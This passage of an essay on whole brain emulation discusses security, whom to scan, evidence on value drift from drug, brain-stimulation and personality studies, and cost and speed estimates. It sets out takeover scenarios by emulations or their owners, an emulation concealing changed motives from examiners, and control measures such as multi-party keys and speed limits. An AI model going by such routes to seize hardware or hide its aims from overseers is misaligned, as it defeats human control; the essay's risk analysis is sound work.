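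The second of these defences would be much harder to use against emulations. A criminal who uses stolen machines to send junk email still has to find somebody who will fall for it, so banks and email companies can reduce the profit. But a criminal who can run an emulated skilled worker on a stolen machine gets valuable work directly from the machine.

A thief could also steal the emulations. A copied file would contain a complete person, whom the thief could question, threaten and restart as often as necessary. The original might not know about the theft. Securing the computers well would therefore protect the emulations from this kind of abuse, in addition to protecting people from the emulations.

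### When openness helps and when it makes things worse

Eckersley and Sandberg base their advice about publishing emulation research on their view of computer security. They think open emulation technology would be safer than secret technology if people can keep the computers secure, but might be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to some arguments that the computers can be kept secure, and so tentatively favour open science and free software that anyone can inspect.

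Openness helps by shortening the leading project's head start. A secret project might be six months ahead of everyone else, which would feel like 500 years to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person. If every laboratory had the same software, the lead might shrink to the week it takes to install it, but even that would feel like 19 years. So openness does much more good when emulations are slow, and the case for it depends on the size of the hardware surplus as well as on security.

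If computers were insecure, the same published software would reach criminals and hostile governments, who could run it on stolen machines. Thousands of small groups might then race to seize hardware, with nobody able to supervise them, rather than one project using its lead to become the single ruler Bostrom describes.

A laboratory can publish a secret later but can't take back a program that strangers have copied, so doubt about security is a reason to delay releasing the last missing piece. The laboratory could also publish some things and withhold others. Open tools for checking whether an emulation is faithful would be useful even to people with no emulation to run. Publishing a scan of a complete human brain would be riskier, because once the rules for simulating it were known, anybody with enough hardware could run an emulation of that person.

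The hopeful assumption dates from 2014, and by 2026 AI systems could find and exploit software flaws with much less human help. This could favour attackers, who can search many old, badly maintained systems and need only one way in. But defenders can use similar AI to find and repair flaws in their own programs before releasing them. Large companies may manage this while hospitals, small businesses and owners of old machines do not, which could leave many computers easy to take over. The advantage might also shift between attackers and defenders several times before anyone emulates a person.

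If AI software can already attack networks at enormous speed, the first human emulation adds less danger than it would have in 2014. The emulation might instead be the victim. One participant in the science-fiction forum thought a highly competent non-human AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. An emulation's kindness would offer no protection in that case, because the AI could edit it.

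### Whom to scan first

A project that expected the first emulation to become powerful would have to choose carefully whose brain to copy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They assume that the copy would inherit the original's whole character and would inevitably become a superintelligence. The claim of inevitability is much too strong, given how little anyone knows about improving an emulated brain, but the choice would still matter if superintelligence were only possible.

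They want someone who dislikes conflict, forms strong personal relationships and has been happy for a long time. Using a psychological scheme that sorts human values into ten types, they also look for someone who cares a lot about achievement, new experiences and independent thought, which are associated with life satisfaction, and relatively little about power or tradition. The candidate should also care about the people around them and the welfare of everyone else.

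These qualities might conflict in an emulation. A curious, independent person who loves novelty would be inclined to find out what happens if she doubles her own memory. A more cautious person might be less interesting to talk to but safer to emulate.

To design the selection process, Feygin and colleagues look at how people have made other important choices. They reject a popular election, which works for presidents partly because other institutions limit a president's power. They would instead look for the qualities expected of a Supreme Court judge, such as impartiality, empathy and wisdom, and they think the first person emulated should also be a capable researcher. They borrow the long training period from the early American astronaut programmes, in which astronauts spent about 570 hours in classrooms. A similar programme would let examiners get to know the candidates and give candidates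 time to withdraw. They would accept only volunteers aged between 21 and 65.

The Human Genome Project excluded its own laboratory staff as DNA donors. A proposed rule for emulation follows that precedent and bars scanning anyone who works on the project, or any of their relatives. Its proponents worry that staff would feel pressure to volunteer and that colleagues couldn't stay objective. The rule would also prevent a founder from choosing himself to be scanned.

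*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a different plan, to emulate AI alignment researchers and run them faster so that safety research could keep up with AI. This plan would select people for their knowledge and would work best with very fast emulations, which are also the most dangerous if the selection goes wrong. The researchers might well help plan the project, in which case the rule against selecting staff would exclude them.

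Destructive scanning makes all of these plans harder. Feygin and colleagues write as though the volunteer will survive the scan, and even worry that protesters might attack the volunteer afterwards. But if the scanner has to slice the brain, a healthy 35-year-old researcher would have to die to take part, and few ethics committees would agree to that. The first candidates would more likely be people who were already dying or who had arranged to have their brains preserved, and the project would have to choose from whoever was available.

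How much the choice of whom to scan matters also depends on which technology arrives last. If computing power arrives last, the first emulation will probably be slow and expensive, and others will have time to join it. If scanning arrives last, a handful of people could become the templates for millions of copies almost immediately, so each choice would matter much more.

### The people who own the copies

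The people who control an emulation could also use it to seize power, and they would need much less luck than an emulation acting for itself. In a separate scenario, Bostrom imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to establish a world government. A group that owned the first emulations might do something similar with a million fast, hard-working copies.

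| | Takeover by an emulation | Takeover by its owners |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to want power | The emulation | The owners |
| Control of the hardware | The emulation has to win it | The owners start with it |
| Self-improvement | Probably necessary | Helpful, but copies and speed may be enough |
| Main precaution | Choosing and testing the person, limiting speed and access | Dividing control among several groups, outside inspection |

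Scanning a kind person helps mainly with the left-hand column. An emulation sees only the surroundings that its owners simulate for it, so they could tell a decent emulated engineer that she was testing her own company's defences when she was breaking into a power grid. If she became suspicious and refused, they could restore a copy of her saved that morning and try a more convincing lie, or buy a scan of someone less scrupulous.

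She would still be some obstacle to the owners. She might need to understand the real world to do useful work, and with a million copies working on different tasks, a few might find out the truth and warn outsiders. But the owners could use Shulman's loyalty tests and frequent restarts to make this much less likely.

Some precautions limit both kinds of takeover. If starting more than a hundred copies required keys held by several organisations that distrusted each other, neither a rogue emulation nor a rogue director could quickly create a large force of copies. Limiting how fast emulations run would give human inspectors time to understand what the copies were doing. The organisations would need secure computers to enforce either rule, and would have to agree on the rules before one of them had a large lead.

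A takeover by emulations would be hard to distinguish from a takeover by their owner if the owner was the person scanned. A company founder who emulated himself would have the owner's hardware and legal authority from the first day, as well as an emulation's speed. His copies would start with his ambitions, and they might feel that they were only taking charge of what was already theirs.

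## Studies of living people: how altered brains, long lives and power change values

Nobody has studied an emulation, so it is unknown whether a founder's copies would keep the ambitions they started with. The available evidence comes from living people and applies to emulations only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, because a faithful emulation would have the same circuits that drugs and electrodes alter in patients, would keep gaining experience, and might hold office. It is weakest for results that depend partly on ageing bodies, thinking at ordinary human speed or the prospect of death.

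### Drugs that create cravings

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces the brain's supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. These help patients move, but some patients develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

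The largest survey of them is the DOMINION study, whose researchers interviewed 3,090 patients at specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. They found at least one disorder in 13.6% of patients: 5.7% bought compulsively, 5.0% gambled, 4.3% binged on food and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour, with some patients in more than one group. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random from those with scheduled appointments, and a drug manufacturer supported the study. The manufacturer had no obvious reason to want a high figure.

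DOMINION assessed patients at a single point in time, so it missed anyone who had recovered or would develop a problem later. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) describes a French study that followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years. The team estimated that 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had. These figures may be too high for Parkinson's patients in general, because the patients were fairly young (62 on average) and younger patients are more prone to the disorders.

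Neither team assigned the drugs at random, but other evidence also suggests that the drugs are responsible. Two comparisons of untreated Parkinson's patients with healthy people found no difference in impulse-control symptoms. Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* that the same disorders occur in people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs or pituitary disease. In a betting task, the agonist ropinirole increased rats' preference for uncertain rewards whether or not researchers had damaged their dopamine cells.

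Stopping the drug often helps, but it doesn't always reverse the change. The French team followed 30 patients with a disorder who stopped taking their agonist, and half were free of the disorder after a year. In one trial that Wolfschlag and colleagues describe, doctors replaced patients' agonists for 12 weeks with levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine. Impulsiveness fell on average, but several patients became more impulsive.

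This is good evidence that a small chemical change can give a person a powerful new motive without much affecting their general intelligence. An engineer could make a similar change to an emulation on purpose, or an error in the simulated learning rules could cause one. The emulation might still pass a test of memory or legal knowledge.

### What the patients suggest about testing an edit

The cravings often take a long time to appear. In one group of patients who had no such disorder when they started an agonist, 39% developed one over four years, and half of those cases began 23 months or more after the first dose. An engineer who tested an edited emulation for six subjective months would therefore probably miss most changes of this kind. But an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience 23 months in a week, so a longer test would take little calendar time.

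The examiners would also need to watch what the emulation did, because asking it might not be enough. Few patients mention impulse control problems unless a doctor asks, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, and doctors had been prescribing the newer dopamine agonists for several years before anyone published the connection. Some patients are ashamed, and others don't link the behaviour to the drug or don't consider it a problem. An emulation that enjoyed its new craving might keep quiet for the same reasons, or because it feared what its examiners would do.

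Most DOMINION patients who took an agonist had no disorder when researchers interviewed them. Younger patients, smokers and people with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems were at greater risk. If engineers made a similar edit to emulations of 100 different people, perhaps 17 would become compulsive and the other 83 could notice the change. A million copies of one person would share the same vulnerability, so the edit might affect very few of them or nearly all. Their surroundings would still make some difference, since DOMINION patients living in the United States were at higher risk than those in Canada.

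### Why a compulsive gambler makes a poor optimiser

These disorders look like a step towards runaway optimisation, because one desire grows and leaves less room for the others. The closest example is punding, a related condition in which patients repeatedly handle or sort objects for no purpose. An emulation with a similar urge and unlimited hardware might devote a great deal of computation to something no one else valued.

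However, a dangerous optimiser would also have to be patient enough to hide its aims, build up resources and put off rewards for years. Patients with impulse-control disorders tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A person who empties a bank account in a casino, for example, has a narrow goal but pursues it badly. In the animal experiments, the drugs often make rats and mice choose options that leave them worse off in the long run.

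This comparison is less reassuring if emulations are under selection, because employers could discard the impulsive copies and keep the rare one that was both obsessed with its work and good at planning. We can't tell from these patients how often an edit would produce such a copy, since their doctors were trying to treat stiffness and tremor and weren't looking for useful obsessions.

### The man who listened only to Johnny Cash

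A desire can also become narrow without making the person impulsive or unhappy. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

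Mr B. had never cared much about music, though he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs for decades. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's records and listened to almost nothing else for years. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash without noticing it and went back to his old favourites.

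The doctors don't think this was a new compulsion, because Mr B. enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before listening and wasn't upset if something stopped him. They suggest that the current may have changed how his brain responded to rhythm and tone, or that his new confidence may have drawn him to a singer who suited it. His taste changed back when the battery died, which makes a direct effect of the current more likely, since confidence would probably take longer to fade. The doctors didn't test this by secretly switching the device on and off, so his expectations could have contributed.

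Mr B. never got tired of the songs, and this is the detail most relevant to emulations. Agent A, in the gamble for the world's resources, was safe because it valued each additional unit less than the one before. The electrodes seem to have weakened that effect in Mr B., at least for one singer's songs. If circuits like these partly set the limit on human wants, an edit could raise or remove that limit without the emulation feeling that anything had gone wrong.

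Still, Mr B. did not become a single-minded optimiser. His illness had dominated his life for 46 years, and the treatment left him freer to do other things. His new taste took up only some of his evenings and some shelf space. His case shows that one desire can become narrow and insatiable in an otherwise contented person who still wants other things.

Larger groups of patients don't show a consistent change in character after brain stimulation. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 49 people with Parkinson's disease who named the traits they most feared losing. After the operation, both the patients and their caregivers rated these traits as stronger than before. But in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 32 patients and their relatives described the patients as less conscientious and more neurotic,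 or prone to negative emotions, after treatment. Seventeen had brain stimulation, and 15 had a pump that delivered levodopa.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A patient who values her sense of humour might recover it once she can move and sleep again, and also become less organised. Examiners in an emulation project who checked only the traits they cared about most could similarly miss a change in the others.

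### Sixty-three years in under eight months

People change over their lives even without drugs or electrodes. The longest study of this began in Scotland, where researchers selected 1,208 children born on six days of 1936. In 1950, when they were about 14, their teachers rated each of them from 1 to 5 on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors and invited 635 to take part again, of whom 174 agreed. These participants rated themselves on the same six traits, and each asked a friend or relative to rate them too.

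The researchers left out three people with dementia and compared the two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the children had kept exactly the same order, from least to most persevering, and 0 would mean that the early order did not help predict the later one. The correlations between the teachers' ratings and the participants' own were between −0.05 and 0.12, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The correlation for dependability, a combined measure of all six traits, was −0.04.

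Harris and colleagues also summarise several shorter studies, which found more stability. The table gives the chance that a person who scored above average the first time did so again the second time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows how long an emulation running at 100 times human speed would take to live through the same number of years.

| People studied | Years between ratings | Correlations | Chance of staying above average | Time at 100 times human speed |
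|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, from middle age to about 77 | 30 | 0.28 to 0.74 | 59% to 77% | 3.6 months |
| Hawaiian schoolchildren, to midlife | about 40 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 50% to 59% | 4.8 months |
| Harvard graduates, from 22 to 67 | 45 | 0.19 to 0.38 | 56% to 62% | 5.4 months |
| Children aged 5 to 7, to ages 55 to 62 | about 50 | 0.16 to 0.38 | 55% to 62% | 6 months |
| Scottish children, from 14 to 77 (self-ratings) | 63 | −0.05 to 0.12 | 48% to 54% | 7.6 months |

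The Scottish result probably exaggerates how much people changed, because the measurements were crude, with only one question for each trait. The teachers seem to have given cleverer children better ratings across the traits, and teachers judge pupils differently from how pensioners judge themselves. Even when participants and their friends both rated the participants at age 77, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48.

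Errors of this kind push correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in each set of ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which could easily be missed in a study of 171 people. The participants had also been more intelligent and more dependable as children than the full group, and this narrower range would lower the correlations further. When Harris and colleagues used a model that allowed for the different kinds of rater, they got 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness. They admit that this model makes strong assumptions, and the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance.

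### How far a long life carries people

The studies suggest that it would be better to scan a mature adult than a very young one. Personality changes fastest in childhood and adolescence, and the men first tested in middle age stayed the most similar over 30 years. A 50-year-old's character is therefore likely to be a better guide to her emulation's character over its first few decades than a 21-year-old's would be.

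All of these studies measured traits, which are different from values. A conscientious person can work hard for a charity or for a secret police force, and someone may become calmer over 40 years while keeping the same religion and politics. The correlations also measure only how people rank relative to each other, so they miss changes that everyone shares. If a thousand emulations all lost the same amount of patience with slow biological people, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. A shared change could matter more than any change in ranking, because no one in the group would be left to object.

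The Scottish pensioners had also stayed within the normal range of human character. Some had become more persevering since childhood and others less, but none had become a kind of person their teachers would have found incomprehensible. One human lifetime seems to change people within the ordinary range of human variety. Producing minds truly foreign to us would take something more, such as edits, selection or a much longer life.

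At 100 times human speed, an emulation would live through 1,000 subjective years in a decade, far longer than any study has followed a person. If the correlation between a trait and its starting level halved every 30 subjective years, it would fall to about a thousandth of its original value after 300, or three calendar years. But inherited temperament might keep pulling people back towards their starting point, so the correlation might level off. The table provides only weak evidence for this, because the 50-year study found more stability than the 40-year one, but the two teams measured different people in different ways.

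An emulation would avoid some causes of value change. A scanned adult wouldn't go through puberty again, and engineers could leave out dementia and failing health. But an emulation might spend decades of subjective time in simulated rooms, talking mostly to copies of itself and waiting ten minutes or more for a human colleague to finish a sentence. No living person has experienced that, so these studies can't show whether an emulation's values would change more or less than an old person's.

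### Power and concern for other people

Psychologists can't give volunteers absolute power, so they usually make some people feel slightly more powerful than others and measure what changes. The first experiment in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* had 146 participants. The high-power group rated their sense of power at 4.26 on average, compared with 3.62 in the low-power group. The high-power group also reported less empathy and had less negative automatic reactions to violence on an indirect test.

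In the statistical analysis, the difference in empathy accounted for part of the difference in attitudes to violence. This fits the idea that power reduces empathy and that less empathy makes violence more acceptable, but it doesn't prove it, because the experimenters changed participants' sense of power but didn't directly change their empathy. The participants also didn't hurt anyone or give any orders. Those who felt more powerful reacted slightly less negatively to violence on a test, which is very different from ordering soldiers to fire on a crowd.

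Research on income, which is related to power but distinct from it, shows how uncertain such findings can be. In 2013, Côté, Piff and Willer reported that when wealthier participants empathised with a disadvantaged member of a group, they took less money at that person's expense in an online task. In *Two replications of an investigation on empathy and utilitarian judgement* (2017), Babcock, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, publishing their plans in advance. The first replication did not find the effect, but the second found a similar pattern. When they combined their results with the original ones, the range of plausible values included an effect as large as the one first reported.

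If the effect is real, it is mildly encouraging, because it means a simple reminder of someone's situation can influence the way well-off people treat them. An emulation in office might respond to such reminders too, but control of a country's computers is a much greater temptation than a few dollars in an online task.

Autocrats provide evidence about much greater power, held for decades over real victims. Their lives could show whether rulers become more suspicious, give up earlier ideals or lose interest in criticism. It is hard to establish that power caused these changes, because ruthless people may be more likely to seize and keep power, and there is no otherwise identical person without power to compare each autocrat with. Autocrats also grow old, fear assassination and spend years among flatterers, which might change them too.

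Emulation would make that comparison possible. Researchers could start two copies of the same saved person, put one in charge of a simulated country and give the other a desk job. At 100 times human speed, both would have ten years of experience in about five weeks. If researchers repeated this with many people, they might learn who could be trusted with power, but they would also turn some of the copies into tyrants. The results would be less reliable if the copies suspected that their country wasn't real.

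History is no guide to very long rule, because autocrats eventually die and their successors sometimes reverse their policies. An emulated ruler running at 100 times human speed could spend 200 subjective years in office within two calendar years, with no need for a successor.

### Which changes a restart would undo

If power does reduce empathy, it may do so quickly, since the effect in the experiment appeared within a single session. Shulman's guards would return to a saved state after every shift, which would remove any craving that had developed since the save and prevent slow changes in character over decades. But a copy that woke up in command of an army would feel powerful again straight away, so restarting it every eight hours would do little to protect the people under its control.

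The evidence on drugs is the strongest of the three, because the results from patients, healthy animals and people who stop treatment are consistent. It makes narrow compulsion in an edited emulation quite plausible, though the patients' impatience is a reason to doubt that such an emulation could take over the world by itself. The personality studies are more relevant to domination by unfamiliar minds. They give much stronger support to the fear that a copy may stop resembling the person someone chose to scan than to the fear that it would become foreign to people in general.

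The research on power is the weakest, but it concerns the catastrophe that would require the least change in a person's values. A ruler who already wanted to be safe, admired and obeyed would only need to care somewhat less about everyone else to cause it.

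## Laboratory simulations and engineering estimates: fidelity, cost, speed and date

An emulated person could rule for 200 years only if somebody first built a working emulation and paid for the computers to run it. Neuroscientists and engineers know much more about these requirements than about how a copied person would use power. Their results also matter for value drift, because an emulation that learns in the wrong way won't stay like the person it came from.

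Scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model have all become easier since Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can now record about a hundred times as much data per second from living brains. Tracing one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for the first worm map, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae.

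### Worms, flies and fish

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated 96-muscle body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their neuron models against electrical recordings for only five cells and estimated the rest from groups of similar cells. They also had a computer adjust the connections until the network's overall activity matched recordings from real worms, so the match is partly a result of that fitting. The model can't learn and doesn't represent any particular worm.

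The worm is hard to emulate partly because it twists as it crawls, which makes its neurons difficult to track under a microscope. The best recordings cover about half of them, in worms held still. A wiring map also leaves out much of how neurons affect one another. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes the map predicted. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch.

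The Berkeley fruit-fly model, which gives every neuron the same firing threshold, does surprisingly well despite such gaps. It has more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and its builders tuned only one number, the overall strength of a connection, using known fly responses to sugar. They compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. But these predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming, two of the best-understood fly behaviours. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the tests, and the model can't fly, court a mate or learn. Schons led the project behind the 2025 report, so the two sources aren't independent.

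Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful brain simulation, although it makes virtual flies with bodies, like the one Eon Systems showed in March 2026, look more impressive. Another team's simulated fly walks, makes rapid turns in the air and steers along winding trenches, but its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly to imitate real flies.

Fish larvae may soon provide a better test. Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain to map its connections. They expected to finish the map in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, modellers can check whether a network built from the map behaves like the scanned brain.

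### Mice and people

| Animal | Neurons | How much of the wiring is mapped | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All, in about ten animals | 136 neurons, one kind of movement, no learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Nearly the whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Scanned, with checking under way | Separate circuits and simple whole-brain models |
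| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Regions such as a 50,000-neuron piece of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre | All the neurons, heavily simplified, with guessed wiring |

The step from fly to mouse is a factor of 500. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a full mouse map would take up to 17 years, and that correcting the tracing program's mistakes by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. One reason is a tracing program from Google Research that cuts human checking about 80-fold, which would reduce the Wellcome figure to between $90 million and $260 million. Another is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a gel and swell it until its finest connections are visible under ordinary microscopes. Researchers have imaged entire mouse brains this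 way, but not sharply enough to map every connection. The American government's current project aims to scan only a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Recording a mouse's brain activity is harder than mapping the brain's structure, because dead tissue can be imaged over years while a living brain has to be recorded as it works. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in the mouse's cortex, just over 1% of the neurons in its brain, and physical limits may prevent them from ever following all 70 million. Modellers will therefore have to infer how a mouse neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, using what they learn from fish and flies.

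In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip that AI companies use. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took roughly ten hours to compute. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulated neurons had an average of 600 connections each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation shows that computers can hold a network of this size, but it did not reproduce anyone's memories.

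### From five minutes to fifty years

Even small errors make a model's activity diverge quickly from that of a real brain. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for at most about 20 seconds. If accuracy kept improving with more data as it had in the study, two-minute forecasts would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. An emulation of a person has to remember and change as that person would, but it doesn't have to match every signal for years.

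*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* groups changes in the brain by how long they take. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and biologists have known the equations for decades. Connections between neurons briefly strengthen or weaken over fractions of a second. Lasting changes in strength, which memory depends on, take minutes or hours, and growing or removing connections takes days or weeks. Scientists understand the slower processes least, and most demonstrations leave them out. An emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory.

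The slow learning rules are hard to measure because microscopes that show individual connections in enough detail destroy the tissue. They can record a connection's strength at one moment, but not how it changed overnight. Scientists could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve and examine different ones at different times. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, since nobody has worked out the full learning rules for even one type of neuron.

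An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably seem fine at first. The scan would have recorded the connections that hold its memories and habits, so it would recognise its family, tell the right stories and do its old job. The error would affect only what it learned afterwards.

Suppose that a woman's concern for strangers rises by 1% whenever one is kind to her and falls by 1% whenever one is rude, and that she meets one of each every day. After 1,000 days, her concern is at 90% of its original level. Now suppose that her emulation has the same experiences, but rudeness reduces its concern by 1.1%:

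| Days of experience | The woman's concern for strangers | Her emulation's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 33% |

A ten-day test would miss the error. If the error went the other way and rudeness reduced concern by only 0.9%, the emulation would end up two and a half times as concerned about strangers as she was at the start. These numbers are invented, and real brains have ways of restoring balance that modellers might be able to copy. But a small bias repeated every day is much more dangerous than random errors, because it doesn't average out. The cravings that some Parkinson's patients develop suggest that a change in brain chemistry can change what a person wants in this way.

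It would also be difficult to notice, because scanning destroys the original and would leave no living woman to compare with the emulation after three years. Engineers could compare emulated mice with real ones, but they would learn little about loyalty or fairness from mice.

If the learning rules are much the same for everyone, a mistake in modelling them would appear in every emulation. Choosing 500 varied and decent people to scan would give little protection, because their emulations might all drift in the same direction. Unfamiliar minds could then come to dominate without competition or a tyrant. But engineers who found the mistake could correct it in every emulation at once.

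Schons adds that the first emulations will probably be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would behave like a human being but would not be a copy of any particular person. If he is right, choosing carefully whom to scan would not improve the first emulations, and their character would depend on how the modellers combined the data.

### The price of one mind

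The most detailed recent estimate of what an emulation would cost to run is in the same 2026 essay, by the LessWrong user djbinder. Its calculations are rough and based mainly on the 2025 report. The author says the ideas are their own but used Claude, an AI model, extensively for the calculations and writing. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. Readers can check the arithmetic, but several inputs are guesses.

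The calculation begins with 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. A computer that updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, with eight arithmetic steps per update, has to do about 14 billion billion steps a second. That would require about 200,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies widely use. Moving the data between memory and processor that often would raise the number to at least 400,000.

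Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, since a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and stores numbers less precisely, a few thousand chips can do the arithmetic. But the chips must still hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Memory therefore determines how many chips an emulation needs. The essay assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

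| Case | H100-class chips | Cost per hour | Emulations that all AI chips could run at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| Central | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Pessimistic | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |

The last column uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If 1% of them ran emulations, there would be 20 emulations in the central case.

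Each emulation would also be slow by the standards of the takeover scenarios. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one step. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves time for the chips to exchange signals. Ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. At more than a hundred times human speed, a message between chips would take longer than the whole step, so adding chips wouldn't help.

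To an emulation running at five times human speed, a daily inspection would seem to come every five days, and a court order that took two weeks to obtain would seem to take ten. People could probably keep up with an emulation at that speed. The speeds in many discussions of emulation, a hundred or a thousand times human speed, would require a different kind of hardware or a much smaller model of the brain.

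### How far could an emulation shrink?

The essay's figures are less certain than they look. Its main text presents discarding the weakest synapses as a possible further saving, but according to the appendix, the central estimate of 20,000 chips already assumes this. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation still works without these synapses, which might be mostly noise or might store some of what the person recently learned. Keeping them all would put the cost at about $80,000 an hour. The time that tens of thousands of chips would lose passing signals to one another is also a guess, because published tests of this method cover only networks on a single chip.

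The largest uncertainty is in the opposite direction. The essay cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a computer might match the brain's abilities with a million billion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than even the slimmed-down emulation needs. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic, for $30 an hour. If an emulation's memory and arithmetic could both shrink that far, the chips of 2026 could run more than two million emulations. Emulations would then be cheaper than skilled workers, and Hanson's subsistence economy would no longer look far-fetched.

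However, Carlsmith's figure is for matching what brains can do, and a program might do that without reproducing any particular person. Engineers would probably make a smaller version of a particular person by distillation, which means training a compact network to imitate a large one. The essay's author thinks this could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour but doubts that it would capture how their beliefs develop over years. The training data might also have to come from running the full emulation for years of its own time, which would be expensive and possibly cruel.

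Distillation could also lose the traits that matter for safety. A compact copy learns from situations that come up in training, so it might imitate someone's conversation perfectly without having learned how she would react to being offered control of a government. Being a good imitation also wouldn't guarantee that it wanted the same things she does. The cheapest emulations, which would be the easiest to copy by the million, might therefore be the least faithful.

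### How long until an emulation is worth its wages?

The essay compares an emulation at $40,000 an hour with a senior professional at $200. The emulation costs 200 times as much, so its price would have to halve between seven and eight times to match. This would take about 15 years, until 2041, if computing prices halve every two years, as in the earlier example about surplus hardware, or about 23 years if they halve every three. If the $40,000 emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour's human thought would cost $8,000, and the wait would fall to about 11 or 16 years respectively.

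Memory makes this conversion less certain. Engineers usually measure chip progress by how much arithmetic a dollar buys, but an emulation mostly needs fast memory, whose price may fall more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. About 5,600 of these could replace 20,000 H100s, which hold less memory each, but each would cost more to rent than an H100.

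Even if running an emulation cost no more than a human wage, it might not compete with AI. The chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and cheaper chips would cut the cost of both by the same proportion. The ratio would improve only if engineers reduced the computing power needed for emulations faster than they reduced it for AI models. An employer who only wants legal work done would have little reason to emulate a lawyer instead of using AI.

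High running costs don't protect against governments or very rich founders, who could afford the roughly $350 million a year needed to run one emulation at 2026 prices. A dictator could pay for an immortal copy of himself but not for Shulman's army of loyal guards, since a police force of a million copies would cost $350 trillion a year, roughly three times what the whole world produces.

### Forecasts of arrival

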